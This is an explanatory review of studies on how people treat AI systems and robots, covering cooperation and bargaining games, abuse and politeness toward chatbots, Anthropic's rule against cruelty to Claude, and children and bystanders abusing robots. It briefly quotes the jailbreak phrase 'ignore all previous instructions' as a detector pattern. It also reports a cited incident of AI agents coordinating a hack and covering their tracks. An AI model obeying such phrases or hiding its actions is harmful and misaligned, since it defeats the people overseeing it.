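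A newer experiment, *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), found no penalty against AI. In it, 234 people played repeated prisoner's dilemmas, most of them with the language model GPT-5.2. Participants cooperated with the model in 49% of rounds without any chat, 84% when they could chat with it before the first round, and 85% when they could chat before every round. People who chatted with a human before every round cooperated about 8 percentage points less than those who chatted with the AI.

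Anwar and Georgalos found no penalty when people could chat. But they didn't have any humans play each other without chatting, so they can't tell whether chatting removed a penalty or there was none to begin with.

High cooperation in a repeated game is also weak evidence that people care about their partner, because even a player who doesn't care can do best by cooperating. GPT-5.2 usually started by cooperating and then copied the participant's previous move. In each round, a player got 30 points if both cooperated, 37 for defecting against a cooperator and 17 if both defected. After each round there was an 80% chance of another one, so a game lasted five rounds on average. Someone who always cooperated with such a partner could expect 150 points, while someone who always defected could expect 105, with 37 in the first round and 17 in each of the other four.

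The researchers estimated that, with chat before every round, 40% of participants playing the AI cooperated unconditionally, compared with 15% of those playing a human. This may not reflect generosity, because the AI rarely defected first, so there were few chances to find out whether these people would have continued to cooperate if it had. One-shot games may give better evidence, because the partner can't retaliate later. Anwar and Georgalos cite work by Niszczota and colleagues which found that communication raises cooperation with language models in those games too.

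### When humans share the gains or losses

Another 2026 experiment found that people in groups cooperated about as much with a supposed AI as with a supposed human. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026) put participants in groups of three with a bot as the fourth player, and told them that this player was either a human or an AI. In each of ten rounds, every player received 100 tokens and chose how many to put into a shared pot. The researchers multiplied the pot by 1.5 and divided it equally among the four. The 236 participants in the final analysis contributed about as much under either label. An equivalence test, which checks whether a difference is small enough to ignore, put any effect of the label below 5 tokens.

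In this game, however, people couldn't withhold money from the AI without also withholding it from humans. If you put in all 100 tokens, the pot pays out 150, or 37.5 to each of the four players, so the two other humans get 75 between them and the AI gets 37.5. Participants also saw only the group's total contribution, so they couldn't tell what the AI had put in. Mutzner and colleagues think this hid differences that might otherwise have led people to treat the AI differently. Their result shows that a group can still cooperate when one member is an AI, but we can't infer much from it about how people would treat the AI if they could single it out.

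In a much larger study from November 2026, *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri had 2,234 participants bargain in groups of three over how to divide 12 points. Any two players could make a deal and leave the third with nothing. All the players were human, but each saw the other two labeled "Human" or "AI" and didn't know their own label. Each group played ten rounds, and one randomly chosen round determined the players' bonuses.

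In groups with both labels, players labeled "AI" earned about 18% less per round than players labeled "Human" (£0.73 against £0.88). Other players left them out of deals slightly more often, but most of the gap arose because they received smaller shares when included. "Human" players facing one opponent of each kind opened by offering 3.3 points to the "Human" and 2.4 to the "AI". "AI" players, who didn't know how they appeared to others, also offered less to opponents labeled "AI".

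Unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, players here had a reason to favor humans, since points not given to the AI could go to another human. Preferring the human therefore doesn't imply that the AI counts for nothing. This reason doesn't fully explain the lower offers to AIs, though. When both opponents were AIs, players offered each of them about half a point less than they offered each opponent in an all-human pair, leaving about one more point for themselves.

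Godazgar and colleagues told some groups that the AI was acting independently and others that it was acting on behalf of a human. If people give machines less because a machine loses nothing, the gap should have shrunk when a human stood to lose. It was £0.16 with the independent AI and £0.15 with the AI acting for a human. The study can't rule out a modest effect of the description, but there is little sign that players made allowances for the person behind the AI. This result differs from von Schenk and colleagues' findings, perhaps because a person mentioned in the instructions is easy to forget during two minutes of bargaining.

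Players may also have offered an AI less because they expected it to accept less, which would be good bargaining and not necessarily a sign of disregard. Godazgar and colleagues leave open whether their results reflect such expectations, a belief that AIs matter less, or both. To help distinguish these explanations, researchers could ask players for the lowest offer they think each opponent would accept, much as Karpus and colleagues asked players whether they expected their partners to cooperate.

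## Insulting chatbots and being polite to them

Participants in the bargaining games could earn money by treating an AI badly, but people also swear at chatbots without any payment. *Don't get irrit-AI-ted* (Cawley, 2026) cites a report that a third of US chatbot users have sworn at or insulted one. Many people also say "please" and "thank you" to chatbots, again with no obvious reward. Much of the evidence on the abuse comes from conversation logs.

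### Early chatbots and voice assistants

In 2008, Antonella De Angeli and Sheryl Brahnam published one of the first counts of abusive language in people's conversations with a chatbot, the prize-winning Jabberwacky. About 10% of the word stems were abusive, and about 11% of the sample dealt with hard-core sex. De Angeli and Brahnam suspected that research supporting the media equation had left out this kind of behavior. Their figures measure vocabulary, not the number of abusive people, so a few users who swore constantly could account for most of the abusive language.

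Voice assistants brought the problem to wider attention. In 2019 UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, published a report called *I'd Blush if I Could*, the former reply of Apple's Siri to users who called it a bitch. In 2018, Amanda Cercas Curry and Verena Rieser had tested how assistants and chatbots responded to sexual harassment and found that the commercial ones mostly avoided answering.

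To study the abuse itself, *ConvAbuse* (Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Rieser, 2021) collected messages that people had sent to three systems. Alana v2 was a social chatbot with a female voice that people talked to through Amazon's Alexa. CarbonBot used Facebook Messenger to try to sell people carbon offsets for their flights. ELIZA was an online version of a 1960s program that imitates a psychotherapist.

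Eight gender studies students rated 6,837 messages on a scale from +1 (not abusive) to −3 (strongly abusive), with at least three students rating each message. Any rating below 0 counted as abuse, even though −1 meant only that a message was impolite or mildly offensive. The students sometimes disagreed about messages such as "wtf", which some considered abusive and others took as an expression of surprise or frustration.

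About 20% of the ratings were abusive, and 92% of the abuse was aimed at the system itself. Sexual harassment made up about 40% of it, sexism 19% and attacks on the system's intelligence 12%.

The 20% figure is not the normal rate of abuse, because Cercas Curry and colleagues deliberately included Alana and ELIZA conversations with many swear words and slurs to get enough abuse to study. They rated every CarbonBot message, and only 6.7% of those ratings classed a message as abusive. The CarbonBot figure is therefore the only one of the three that resembles an ordinary rate, and it comes from people talking to a sales bot. The researchers also cite earlier work that put the abusive share of users' messages between 5% and 30%.

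### Counts from language model logs

*How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (Zeng, Hasan and He, 2026) analyzes a much larger dataset of 777,453 English conversations with 25 language models, containing about 1.5 million user messages. The conversations are from 2023, mostly from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models.

The researchers used two automatic detectors. One searched for hostile or coercive phrases aimed at the model, such as insults, threats and "ignore all previous instructions", a typical line in jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to break its safety rules. The other was OpenAI's moderation system, which flags toxic content whether or not it is aimed at the model. Of all messages, 4.96% were flagged by at least one detector.

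Most of the flagged messages didn't mistreat the chatbot. Someone who asks for a racist joke, for example, wants toxic content but isn't attacking the chatbot. After narrowing the moderation categories and correcting for false alarms, Zeng and colleagues estimated that 0.90% of messages mistreated the chatbot.

Even the 0.90% is mostly not insults. The table shows the four largest categories from the phrase detector. A language model checked a sample of the flagged messages in each category. Multiplying the first two columns gives a rough estimate of how common the behavior was.

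| What the phrase detector looked for | Messages flagged | Flagged messages that were genuine | Estimated share of all messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swearing at the model | 0.79% | 11.5% | 0.09% |
| Aggressive demands | 0.45% | 16.5% | 0.07% |
| Pressure for sexual content | 0.45% | 73.1% | 0.32% |
| Jailbreaks | 0.43% | 82.4% | 0.35% |

The detector flagged insults and threats in about 0.1% of messages, and more than half of those flags were false alarms. With the extra cases the moderation system caught, genuine swearing, insults and threats appear in roughly 0.2% of messages.

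This is compatible with a third of users having insulted a chatbot. If every message had a one-in-500 chance of being hostile, a third of people would have sent a hostile one by about their 200th message. But users who had just sent a hostile message were far more likely than others to send another. The data doesn't identify users, so it can't show how many of them were ever abusive.

A person who read 29 messages that neither detector had flagged found mistreatment in four of them. If that tiny sample was typical, the detectors missed much more than they caught. On the other hand, people went to Chatbot Arena to test models, so they probably attempted more jailbreaks than people do in everyday use.

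A looser definition gives a much higher figure. WildChat is a collection of conversations with free chatbots that the Allen Institute for AI hosted online. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) reports that one version contains 3.2 million conversations and leaves out another 1.54 million, about a third of the total, as toxic. But a filter like this can catch explicit stories that users asked for as well as insults. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) also warns that WildChat's anonymous users may have been unusually interested in getting explicit or prohibited content.

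### Abuse of humanlike chatbots

Keijsers, Bartneck and Eyssel (2021), in *What's to bullying a bot?*, analyzed 283 conversations with Cleverbot, a chatbot that learns its replies from earlier users. People made more aggressive and sexual comments when Cleverbot behaved more like a human.

In the sacrifice dilemmas, by contrast, people were more inclined to spare a robot if it seemed human. Both findings could be right, because someone trying to provoke a chatbot will get more satisfaction if it sounds offended than if it replies with nonsense, whereas someone trying to save lives has no reason to enjoy a robot's distress.

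But Keijsers and colleagues observed the conversations without varying how Cleverbot behaved, so they can't tell whether its humanlike behavior caused the abuse. The abuse may instead have made Cleverbot seem more human. Because it takes its replies from people, it may answer an insult with a convincingly human one.

It is also unclear how much a chatbot's gender affects the abuse it receives. In the ConvAbuse data, Alana received more sexual harassment and sexist abuse than CarbonBot, which had no gender, or ELIZA, whose only sign of gender was a female-sounding name. Earlier research also found that female chatbots received more sexual abuse than male ones. However, people spoke to Alana aloud and typed to the other two, and they knew Alana was competing in a contest between university teams. Either difference could have changed how they behaved.

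### What an insult can mean

Some insults express anger at a failure. In the Chatbot Arena logs, the phrase detector flagged 3.2% of messages sent right after the model apologized, compared with 1.7% of those sent after other replies. More than half of the apologies that Zeng and colleagues checked offered no real fix, which may have frustrated people. But models apologize more in conversations that are already going badly, so the apologies themselves may not have caused the anger. When the researchers accounted for earlier hostility, the link weakened but didn't disappear.

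This kind of anger is weak evidence of whether people feel moral concern for its target. People swear at printers without having any view about printers' interests, and they also swear at people they love.

Other hostile messages are tests of the model. The phrase detector flagged jailbreaks and other attempts to pressure the model in 1.14% of opening messages but only 0.53% of second messages, so many users must have arrived planning to test the model. They often pasted in text someone else had written. The 6,403 messages flagged as jailbreaks contained only 2,199 different texts.

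Differences between models support this explanation. The share of conversations in which users sent harassing messages ranged from 0.54% for Claude 1 to 7.21% for FastChat-T5, a small open model. The models differed much more in how many harassing first messages they received, before they had replied, than in how many they received later. Zeng and colleagues conclude that most of the variation comes from which users each model attracted.

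People also insult chatbots for fun. *when users get mean these chatbots sass back* (2020) describes the experience of Steve Worswick, who developed the chatbot Mitsuku. His first chatbot was a "six-year-old" teddy bear, and much of the attention it received was sexual. Users of his Santa Claus chatbot made fun of Santa's weight and invited him and Mrs. Claus to a threesome. Worswick found that users insulted a chatbot more when it didn't object. Those users may have enjoyed having power over something that couldn't fight back, or may have just wanted to make a silly program say something funny.

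Sexual aggression is harder to explain as a response to bad service. It may have more to do with how people treat women than with how they treat machines, and UNESCO was concerned that such abuse reinforces negative stereotypes about women. Someone who is certain that the chatbot feels nothing can still object to the abuse for that reason.

Finally, some people are rude because they hope for better answers, and there is a little evidence that this can work. In *Mind Your Tone* (2025), Om Dobariya and Akhil Kumar reported that GPT-4o answered 84.8% of multiple-choice questions correctly when the prompts were very rude and 80.8% when they were very polite. They used only 50 questions, each rewritten in five tones.

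Sustained abuse is a worse tactic. Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave eight AI models harmless tasks, such as fixing code, and then abused them more severely with each message (*How AI Assistants Respond to Repeated Abuse*). By the fifth message, Grok 4.5 was still doing some work on the task in 44 of 48 conversations, but Claude Fable 5 in only 7. Gemini 3.1 Pro ended the exchange in 24 of 48, usually with a short line about leaving the conversation there.

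Insulting a chatbot clearly shows a lack of concern for it only when the person wants to hurt or humiliate it, and even then they may be sure that it can't be hurt. We therefore can't tell from a log of someone's insults whether they would refuse five cents to make the same chatbot beg for mercy.

### Saying please and thank you

Most people say that they are polite to AI. In a 2019 survey by the Pew Research Center, 54% of American smart speaker owners said that they say "please" to the device at least occasionally, and 19% said they do so frequently. In late 2024, the publisher Future asked people about AI more generally, and 67% of its American respondents said they were polite to it. They included 55% who were polite because it was the right thing to do and 12% who were worried about a robot uprising. (It is hard to know how many of the 12% were joking.)

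People can give either reason without believing that an AI has feelings. "The right thing to do" could mean that they owe the AI courtesy, or that they want to stay in the habit of being courteous. Some participants in the AI Harm Game similarly spared the chatbot because they didn't want to be the kind of person who would harm it.

These surveys are also compatible with a third of users having sworn at or insulted a chatbot. People who describe themselves as polite are reporting what they usually do, and that can be true even if they once lashed out after a bad answer.

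There is less evidence of how polite people actually are to chatbots. In April 2025, a social media user wondered how much OpenAI spends on electricity because people say "please" and "thank you" to its models. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, replied "tens of millions of dollars well spent". His reply suggests politeness is common, but it was a quip rather than a measurement.

*Taming Toxic Talk* (2026) found that even people who have posted toxic comments online can be polite to chatbots. The researchers had chatbots talk with such people and closely analyzed 150 of the 553 conversations. Some people tried to manipulate or demean the bots. But the bots often suggested better ways to engage with others online, and many people found this helpful and thanked them.

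Counting polite words in logs would raise the same problems as counting insults. "Please summarize this" is a standard way to phrase a request, and a "please" may belong to an email the user has pasted in. "Thank you" is probably a better sign of courtesy, at least at the end of a conversation, when the user has nothing to gain from saying it. But its absence doesn't indicate rudeness, because a satisfied user may just close the window.

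In an experiment published in 1999 by Clifford Nass, Youngme Moon and Paul Carney, people worked with a computer and then rated its performance. They gave higher ratings when they answered on that same computer than when they answered on a different one or on paper, much as people soften criticism of someone to their face. This suggests that they were being polite to the computer, although Nass and Moon later wrote that participants in such studies insisted they would never treat a computer socially.

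When Evelien Heyselaar repeated the experiment in 2023, people no longer gave the computer higher ratings when they entered the ratings on that same computer. Heyselaar suggests that people respond socially only to emerging technology. But a chatbot gives far more social cues than a desktop computer did in the 1990s, so politeness to chatbots may last longer.

### Anthropic's ban on cruelty to its models

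Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), published on October 8, announced a rule against "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" toward the company's Claude models, starting on November 12. According to CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model*, Anthropic said the rule would apply only in extreme cases, when users are repeatedly cruel to a model for no discernible purpose. Common forms of frustration, pushback, dark creative themes and model testing are exempt.

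This rule would therefore allow much of the hostility in the logs. A user who swears at Claude after its third wrong answer is frustrated, and someone who wants to see how it reacts to an insult may be testing it. The rule is meant for people who are cruel for the sake of it. We can't tell from the message counts how common such people are, because an insult looks the same whether it is an isolated outburst or the fiftieth in a row.

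*Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude* (Sood, 2026) reports that the primary response to abuse is for Claude to end the conversation, and that the policy does not explicitly mention banning people for it. Abusive users could still lose access, because Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) allows the company to warn, limit, suspend or cut off anyone it suspects of breaking its rules. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings* is too broad in describing the rule as a warning that being mean to Claude "would get you banned".

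Anthropic writes in Claude's constitution, which sets out the values it wants the model to have, "We are not sure whether Claude is a moral patient". The company doesn't claim that Claude can suffer, but it considers the possibility that Claude is a moral patient serious enough to justify caution. Banning needless cruelty is one such precaution, and it takes nothing worthwhile from most people. Someone who gives up five cents to spare an AI that probably feels nothing could be reasoning in the same way.

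Mustafa Suleyman, the head of AI at Microsoft, thinks this kind of caution is itself dangerous. *A warning about 'model welfare'* (Suleyman, 2026), an essay published about three weeks before Anthropic announced the ban, states flatly that AIs are not conscious and do not suffer. Suleyman argues that consciousness probably depends on biology, and that Anthropic's reasoning is circular. Anthropic trains Claude on a document that calls Claude's moral status uncertain, he says, so it is no surprise when Claude expresses the same uncertainty.

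Suleyman mainly worries that people might be unable to control an AI trained to think it might be conscious, because he expects it would act as if it were entitled to freedoms and rights. After the ban, a podcast host asked Suleyman whether Microsoft would ever protect its AI's feelings as Anthropic does. TechSpot reports that he answered "No. Not while I'm around" and called efforts to protect the welfare of AI models "very dangerous".

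The point about circular reasoning is good, but it shows only that Claude's remarks about itself are poor evidence, not that Claude has no interests. Suleyman is also more certain than his argument justifies, since he acknowledges that the science of consciousness is unsettled and says only that consciousness "may" require a living system.

The argument about control applies to how companies train their models more than to how users may treat them. A company could prohibit cruelty to a chatbot without training the chatbot to believe that it has feelings. Suleyman also cites a 2026 incident in which about 1,200 AI agents coordinated a hacking attack and covered their tracks. He asks readers to imagine how much worse it would have been if the agents had believed that they had feelings and rights. But the incident can't show that such a belief makes AI harder to control, because by his account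 the agents acted without it.

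## Children who mistreat robots and bystanders who step in

People mostly insult chatbots in private, but when someone mistreats a robot in a public place, bystanders can join in, object or just watch. In a Japanese shopping mall, groups of children blocked a robot's way, called it names and hit it. About half of the children researchers interviewed thought this was stressful or painful for the robot. In laboratory experiments, most adults who saw someone mistreat a robot did something to help it, though hardly anyone told the person to stop.

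### A robot in a shopping mall

Brščić, Kidokoro and colleagues sent Robovie 2, a wheeled robot with arms and a head, around a mall in Osaka for *Escaping from Children's Abuse of Social Robots* (2015). If somebody stood in its way, it politely asked them to move, and if they stayed, it went in the opposite direction. Many children blocked it repeatedly. IEEE Spectrum's *Children Beating Up Robot Inspires New Escape Maneuver System* reports that some hit and kicked it, that one called it an idiot eight times, and that a couple of times a child pounded its head with a bottle.

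Most of the abuse happened when children were in groups and no adults were nearby. Brščić and colleagues used this pattern to predict when abuse was likely, and programmed the robot to escape toward crowds or people taller than 1.4 meters. This reduced the abuse, but repeatedly running to adults leaves the robot less time for its work.

Yamada, Kanda and Tomita (2023), in *Process of Escalating Robot Abuse in Children*, divided incidents of robot abuse into four stages: approaching the robot, mild abuse, physical abuse and severe abuse. Children were more likely to approach if other children were already there, and more likely to start mild or physical abuse if another child was doing the same. They were more likely to escalate if others joined in or encouraged them. These are only correlations, and may arise because rowdy children spend time together. Still, they suggest that we can't tell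 what a child thinks of robots from seeing the child kick one, unless we also know who else was there.

The researchers counted 522 children who visited the area in 12 hours of recordings, and 363 who physically abused the robot in 40 hours. If children visited at the same rate throughout, about one in five physically abused it. This estimate is very rough, because the researchers may have chosen the 40 hours of recordings for the abuse in them. Kanda (2023), in *Moral interaction for social robots*, writes that most users receive such robots well, which is consistent with one child in five attacking them.

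### What the children believed

Tatsuya Nomura and colleagues interviewed 23 children, aged 5 to 9, who had seriously abused the mall robot. According to IEEE Spectrum, 74% (17 children) described it as humanlike and 13% (3 children) as machinelike. Half thought their actions were stressful or painful for the robot. Most did it because they were curious about how the robot would react or enjoyed it, and some because other children were doing it.

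Few studies have recorded both what people believe about a machine's feelings and whether those same people mistreat it. In the AI Harm Game, many adults doubted that a chatbot could suffer but gave up money to spare it. About half of these children hit the robot even though they thought it suffered or was at least stressed.

Nomura and colleagues interviewed only children who had abused the robot, so we can't tell from the interviews whether believing it could be hurt made any difference. If nine in ten of the children who left it alone thought it could be hurt, the belief would have been much more common among them than among the abusers, and it might well have held many of them back. If only half thought so, the belief would have been equally common in both groups and would have had no predictive value.

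Thinking that a robot suffers is also different from thinking that it is wrong to make it suffer, and a five-year-old may not have put the two together. For a curious child, the belief may even have been an incentive. If you kick a robot to see how it reacts, a robot that seems to feel the kick is more interesting than one that doesn't. (People were also more aggressive toward Cleverbot when it behaved more like a human.)

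Children can also be much gentler with robots. IEEE Spectrum describes a demonstration by the radio show Radiolab in which children held a Barbie doll, a live hamster and a Furby (a talking robot toy) upside down. They held the doll that way for a long time but quickly released the hamster. The Furby protested loudly, and the children worried that they were hurting it even though they knew it was a toy.

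### A robot in a closet

Children were much friendlier to another Robovie at the University of Washington. In *Robovie, You'll Have to Go into the Closet Now* (Kahn, Kanda and colleagues, 2012), 90 children aged 9, 12 or 15 each spent about 15 minutes with the robot. The researchers controlled it remotely, though 81% of the children rejected the suggestion that somebody was controlling it. Robovie shook hands, talked about an aquarium, played a guessing game and asked for a hug, and 94% of the children hugged it.

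During the next round of the game, a second experimenter came in and told Robovie to go into the closet because they didn't need it anymore. Robovie replied that this was unfair, that it wanted to keep playing and that it was scared of being alone in the dark. The experimenter said it was just a robot and led it into the closet by the arm.

In an interview straight afterwards, 54% of the children thought the experimenter had been wrong to shut Robovie away, ranging from 37% of the 15-year-olds to 70% of the 12-year-olds. Almost all (98%) said it would be wrong to do this to a person, and none objected to doing it to a broom. Because a few hours in a closet does a robot no damage, these answers are better evidence of concern for the robot itself than objections to throwing one away, which may just reflect its price.

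Kahn and colleagues also applied a stricter test. To pass, a child had to say that shutting Robovie away was wrong, say that it would still be wrong in a country where people do this all the time, and give fairness or Robovie's wellbeing as the reason. For Robovie, 31% of the children passed, compared with 74% for a person.

The children's answers about ownership depended heavily on the question. Only 11% said that a person can't sell Robovie. But when they imagined aliens coming to an Earth inhabited only by robots, 63% said it would not be all right for the aliens to sell the robots. Some children may have taken "can" in the first question to mean "is allowed to", and answered that robots are for sale.

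During the closet scene, Kahn and colleagues recorded a brief spoken response from 1% of the children and a longer one, such as "Woah!", from 3%. So most of the children who later said it was wrong to put Robovie in the closet apparently watched in silence. Their silence is weak evidence that they didn't care, because an adult had made the decision in the adults' own laboratory, Robovie was already arguing its case, and the exchange was over quickly. Some children may also have first considered whether it was wrong when the interviewer asked.

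In the interviews, 60% of the Washington children said that Robovie had feelings. A similar share of the mall children, half, thought they had caused their Robovie stress or pain, so the belief alone can't explain why the first group hugged the robot and the second hit it. The Washington children were older, lived in another country, had an adult in charge and had just made friends with the robot, and any of these could have mattered more.

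### An angry robot

Nishiwaki, Brščić and Kanda (2024) report in *Expressing Anger with Robot for Tackling the Onset of Robot Abuse* that making a robot sound pitiful, emotional or polite has done little to stop children from abusing it. At Kyoto University, they instead tested an angry robot with 23 children aged 7 to 9.

Each child did arithmetic for six minutes, then took a break in a room where a Robovie was driving back and forth on "patrol". An adult showed the child how to block the robot, asked the child to try it, then went to sit in a corner. If the child lost interest, the adult returned up to two times to encourage another try. Each child had four of these breaks, and the researchers gave the robot a different hat and name tag each time so that it would seem like a new robot.

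In one break, the robot stayed calm and kept asking the child to move aside. In the other three, it became mildly angry after the child had blocked it for about 30 seconds, and fully angry about 15 seconds later. The "furious" robot shouted things like "Get out of the way, now!" and turned from side to side. The "quiet" one looked down and warned in a low voice that it was getting angry, and the "scolding" one lectured the child about bullying.

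While the adult sat in the corner, children blocked the calm robot 4.7 times on average and the furious robot 2.9 times. Quiet anger and scolding didn't reliably change how often children blocked the robot. No type of anger reliably reduced the total time children spent in the way, perhaps because some children stood there for a very long time whatever the robot did. The experiment found no reliable difference between fury and the other types of anger, so it doesn't show that shouting at children works better than lecturing them.

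Afterwards, 15 of the 23 children said at least some of the robots had looked troubled, but only four said they had felt sorry for them. Thirteen had been curious or amused. One child felt sorry for the robot but explained, "I give priority to curiosity". These reasons resemble the ones from the mall, although an adult had told the Kyoto children to block the robot, and few did anything worse than stand in front of it.

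Nishiwaki and colleagues suspect that the furious robot put children off because it was scary. Nine children called it scary, compared with seven for the scolding robot, five for the quiet one and none for the calm one. If fear is the explanation, the children who stopped were protecting themselves, and the result is weak evidence that they cared about the robot. Better evidence of concern might come from four children who hardly blocked any of the robots, spending less than ten seconds in front of them over all four breaks. It would be useful to know whether these were the same four children who felt sorry for the robots.

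### Adults who see a robot mistreated

In *Inducing Bystander Interventions During Robot Abuse with Social Mechanisms* (2018), Tan, Vázquez and colleagues staged the abuse of a robot in front of 48 adults in the United States to see what bystanders would do. The robot, Cozmo, is a small toy that moves around on a table and makes noises but doesn't speak. Each participant took turns matching Braille symbols to letters on a tablet with a young man who was working for the researchers. While the experimenter was out of the room, the man kept making mistakes and took out his frustration on Cozmo, first with insults such as "stupid toy" and later by lifting it, pushing its head down, shaking it and finally knocking it over.

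Of the 48 participants, 27 discouraged him in some way, for example by asking why he was angry, but nobody told him outright to stop. The closest anyone came was a remark like "You probably shouldn't do that." Forty-five participants set the robot upright again, 38 in front of him and seven after he had left the room.

In a survey afterwards, 27 participants said they had intervened. The same number had spoken up to the man, but only 16 people were in both groups, and about 15 would be expected by chance, so the survey answers were almost useless for identifying who had spoken up. Participants evidently disagreed about what counts as intervening, since 19 of them had set the robot upright and still said they hadn't intervened.

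The researchers also varied how Cozmo behaved during the Braille test. With half of the participants, it was "empathetic" and acted happy when someone answered correctly and sad when they made a mistake. With the other half, it was "indifferent" and didn't react to the answers. Of the 24 people with the empathetic robot, 17 said they had intervened, compared with 10 of the 24 with the indifferent one. But only four people moved the empathetic robot during the task, while 12 moved the indifferent one, often to get it away from the man.

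Tan and colleagues suggest that people were more willing to move the indifferent robot because it had no part in the task. The empathetic robot had to be upright to react to people's answers, so they may have been more likely to see setting it upright as an intervention. If so, the robot's empathy changed how people described their actions more than how much they helped.

The study also varied how Cozmo responded to the abuse. The robot either ignored it, looked sad and then shut down for 15 seconds, or acted sad at first and angry later. Participants reported more distress when Cozmo shut down than when it acted sad and angry (5.7 versus 4.5 on a seven-point scale), but they didn't intervene significantly more often. Only 16 people saw each response, and nearly everyone set the robot upright anyway, which left little room for a difference.

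Participants who helped the robot had mixed motives. Of their written explanations, 18 mentioned feeling bad for it and 11 said what had happened wasn't right. But 14 mentioned wanting the robot to work, 10 mentioned the good of the experiment, and 9 mentioned not wanting it to break. One person worried about having to pay for repairs ("I don't have robot repair money").

Bystanders can stay silent for reasons other than indifference. Among the answers from the 21 participants who said they hadn't intervened, five were that there was no good reason to, for instance because Cozmo was "just a toy". Another five were that it wasn't their place to tell someone how to treat an object, and three were that they didn't know the man. One participant had been afraid of being judged for caring about a robot.

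### When other robots look sad

At Yale University, Joe Connolly and colleagues tested whether robots could get people to step in when another robot was mistreated. IEEE Spectrum's *Can Robots Keep Humans from Abusing Other Robots?* describes the experiment, which the team presented in 2020. Each participant built things out of wooden blocks with three Cozmo robots and a researcher posing as another participant. When the yellow Cozmo made mistakes, the researcher called it stupid, pushed its head down, shook it and threw it across the table. The robot looked sad and shut down for ten seconds each time. The other two robots did nothing with some participants, but with others they turned toward the yellow robot and looked sad, and the researcher pointed out that they "looked sad for him".

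Participants were more likely to intervene when the other robots looked sad, but they didn't report more empathy for the yellow robot or rate it as more abused. The Yale team suggests that people may have felt empathy without realizing it, that the sad robots may have made the abuser seem like an outsider, or that the robots that did nothing may have made it seem normal not to react.

The researcher's remark may be a simpler explanation. Only participants with the sad robots heard the researcher say that the abuse had upset the others, and this could have encouraged them to speak up. The team could have tested this by having the robots look sad without anyone mentioning it.

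Thirteen participants gave reasons for not stepping in. Six thought it unnecessary, because robots don't have feelings or because the abuse wouldn't break the yellow robot. The other seven gave reasons unrelated to whether the robot mattered. Five felt shy, scared or uncomfortable about confronting the other person, and two were afraid of disrupting the task.

Bystanders can also join in, as the children did in the mall. In a pilot version of the experiment, the robot accidentally destroyed a structure that the participant had helped build. One participant, who had already seen the researcher abuse the robot, then mildly mistreated a robot too. The team changed the script to make the robot's mistakes less annoying.

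People were probably more helpful in these experiments than they would be elsewhere. The abuser was a single stranger who didn't threaten them, the robot was small and cute, and helping it took only a moment. Some of Tan's participants also suspected the man was part of the research team, or thought the researchers wanted to see how people treat robots. Someone who comes across a group of teenagers kicking a delivery robot has more to fear and no reason to think researchers are watching.

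### Judging abuse on video

In February 2015, Boston Dynamics posted a video in which employees kicked its robot dog, Spot, to show that it could keep its balance. Many viewers considered the kicks abusive, and the company has since added disclaimers to such videos saying that the robot is not harmed. Viewers of a recording can't step in, so their judgments count as stated concern. But researchers can show them violence that ethics boards would not allow against a person in a laboratory.

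In *The morality of abusing a robot*, Bartneck and Keijsers (2020) compared how people judge the same abuse of a human and of a robot. They used videos by the special effects company Corridor Digital, which had filmed people taunting, kicking and appearing to shoot an actor, then replaced the actor with a computer-generated robot. One group watched 14 clips with the human victim, and another group watched the same clips with the robot. Both groups rated the behavior on a scale from 1 (forbidden) to 7 (required).

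The average rating was 2.40 for the human victim and 2.53 for the robot, both between "unacceptable" and "frowned upon". The difference was not statistically significant, and the results are hard to reconcile with a true difference of more than about 0.4 points. These figures are from the 127 participants who found the clips realistic and hadn't seen them before. Among all 166, the difference was slightly larger (2.41 against 2.61) but still not significant.

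Bartneck and Keijsers conclude that participants considered mistreating a robot as immoral as abusing a human. But each participant saw only one kind of victim, so nobody had to compare the two. When Kahn and colleagues asked the same children about both, the children objected far more often to putting a person in the closet than to putting a robot there. Bartneck and Keijsers's participants were also rating the bullies' behavior, so they could call it unacceptable because it was cruel or nasty to watch, without thinking that the robot had been wronged.

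In two further clips, the victim fought back. Participants found this less acceptable from the robot (2.99) than from the human (3.74), mainly because the robot's response seemed more abusive to them. Bartneck and Keijsers reason that people who objected to aggression itself should have judged both victims alike. They infer that participants had condemned the earlier abuse because they saw the robot as humanlike. This doesn't follow, because a person can object to bullying whoever the victim is and still be more alarmed by a robot that attacks people.

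They also suggest that people think robots deserve protection from harm but have no right to defend themselves. The closet interviews fit this idea quite well. More than half of the children objected to shutting Robovie away, but only 14% said a person can't own it.

### Angry answers and angry faces

Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Uncanny Valley*, compared people's reported feelings about filmed robot abuse with their facial expressions. Each of 201 people watched one of three videos, about 35 seconds long. In one, a person broke the legs off a spider-like robot one by one. In another, people kicked and pushed a two-legged robot until it fell. In the third, people hit, shoved and taunted a humanoid robot. Software analyzed the viewers' faces through their webcams and counted brief expressions of anger. The viewers then rated their own anger and guilt.

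| Robot in the video | Self-reported anger | Self-reported guilt | Brief angry expressions per viewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spider-like | 3.04 | 2.70 | 0.01 |
| Two-legged | 4.19 | 3.46 | 0.42 |
| Humanoid | 4.12 | 3.15 | 0.06 |

People who watched the two-legged robot reported more anger than those who watched the spider robot, and their faces showed more anger too. People who watched the humanoid reported about as much anger as those who watched the two-legged robot, but their faces showed hardly more anger than those of people who watched the spider.

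The facial measure is too crude to show that people exaggerated their anger about the humanoid. Viewers averaged only 0.16 angry expressions each, so at least four in five showed none, and a few expressive people could have produced most of the difference between the groups. People can also be angry without scowling, or frown because they are concentrating.

Yang and colleagues write that both the two-legged robot and the humanoid made people feel significantly guiltier than the spider robot did, but their detailed comparison supports this only for the two-legged robot. Viewers also found the two-legged robot the eeriest, and the researchers conclude that eeriness makes people more protective. But each robot appeared in just one video, with its own kind of abuse, so viewers may have been reacting to the abuse rather than to the robot's looks. To separate the two, researchers would have to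 show all three robots being abused in the same way, much as Bartneck and Keijsers did with their two victims.

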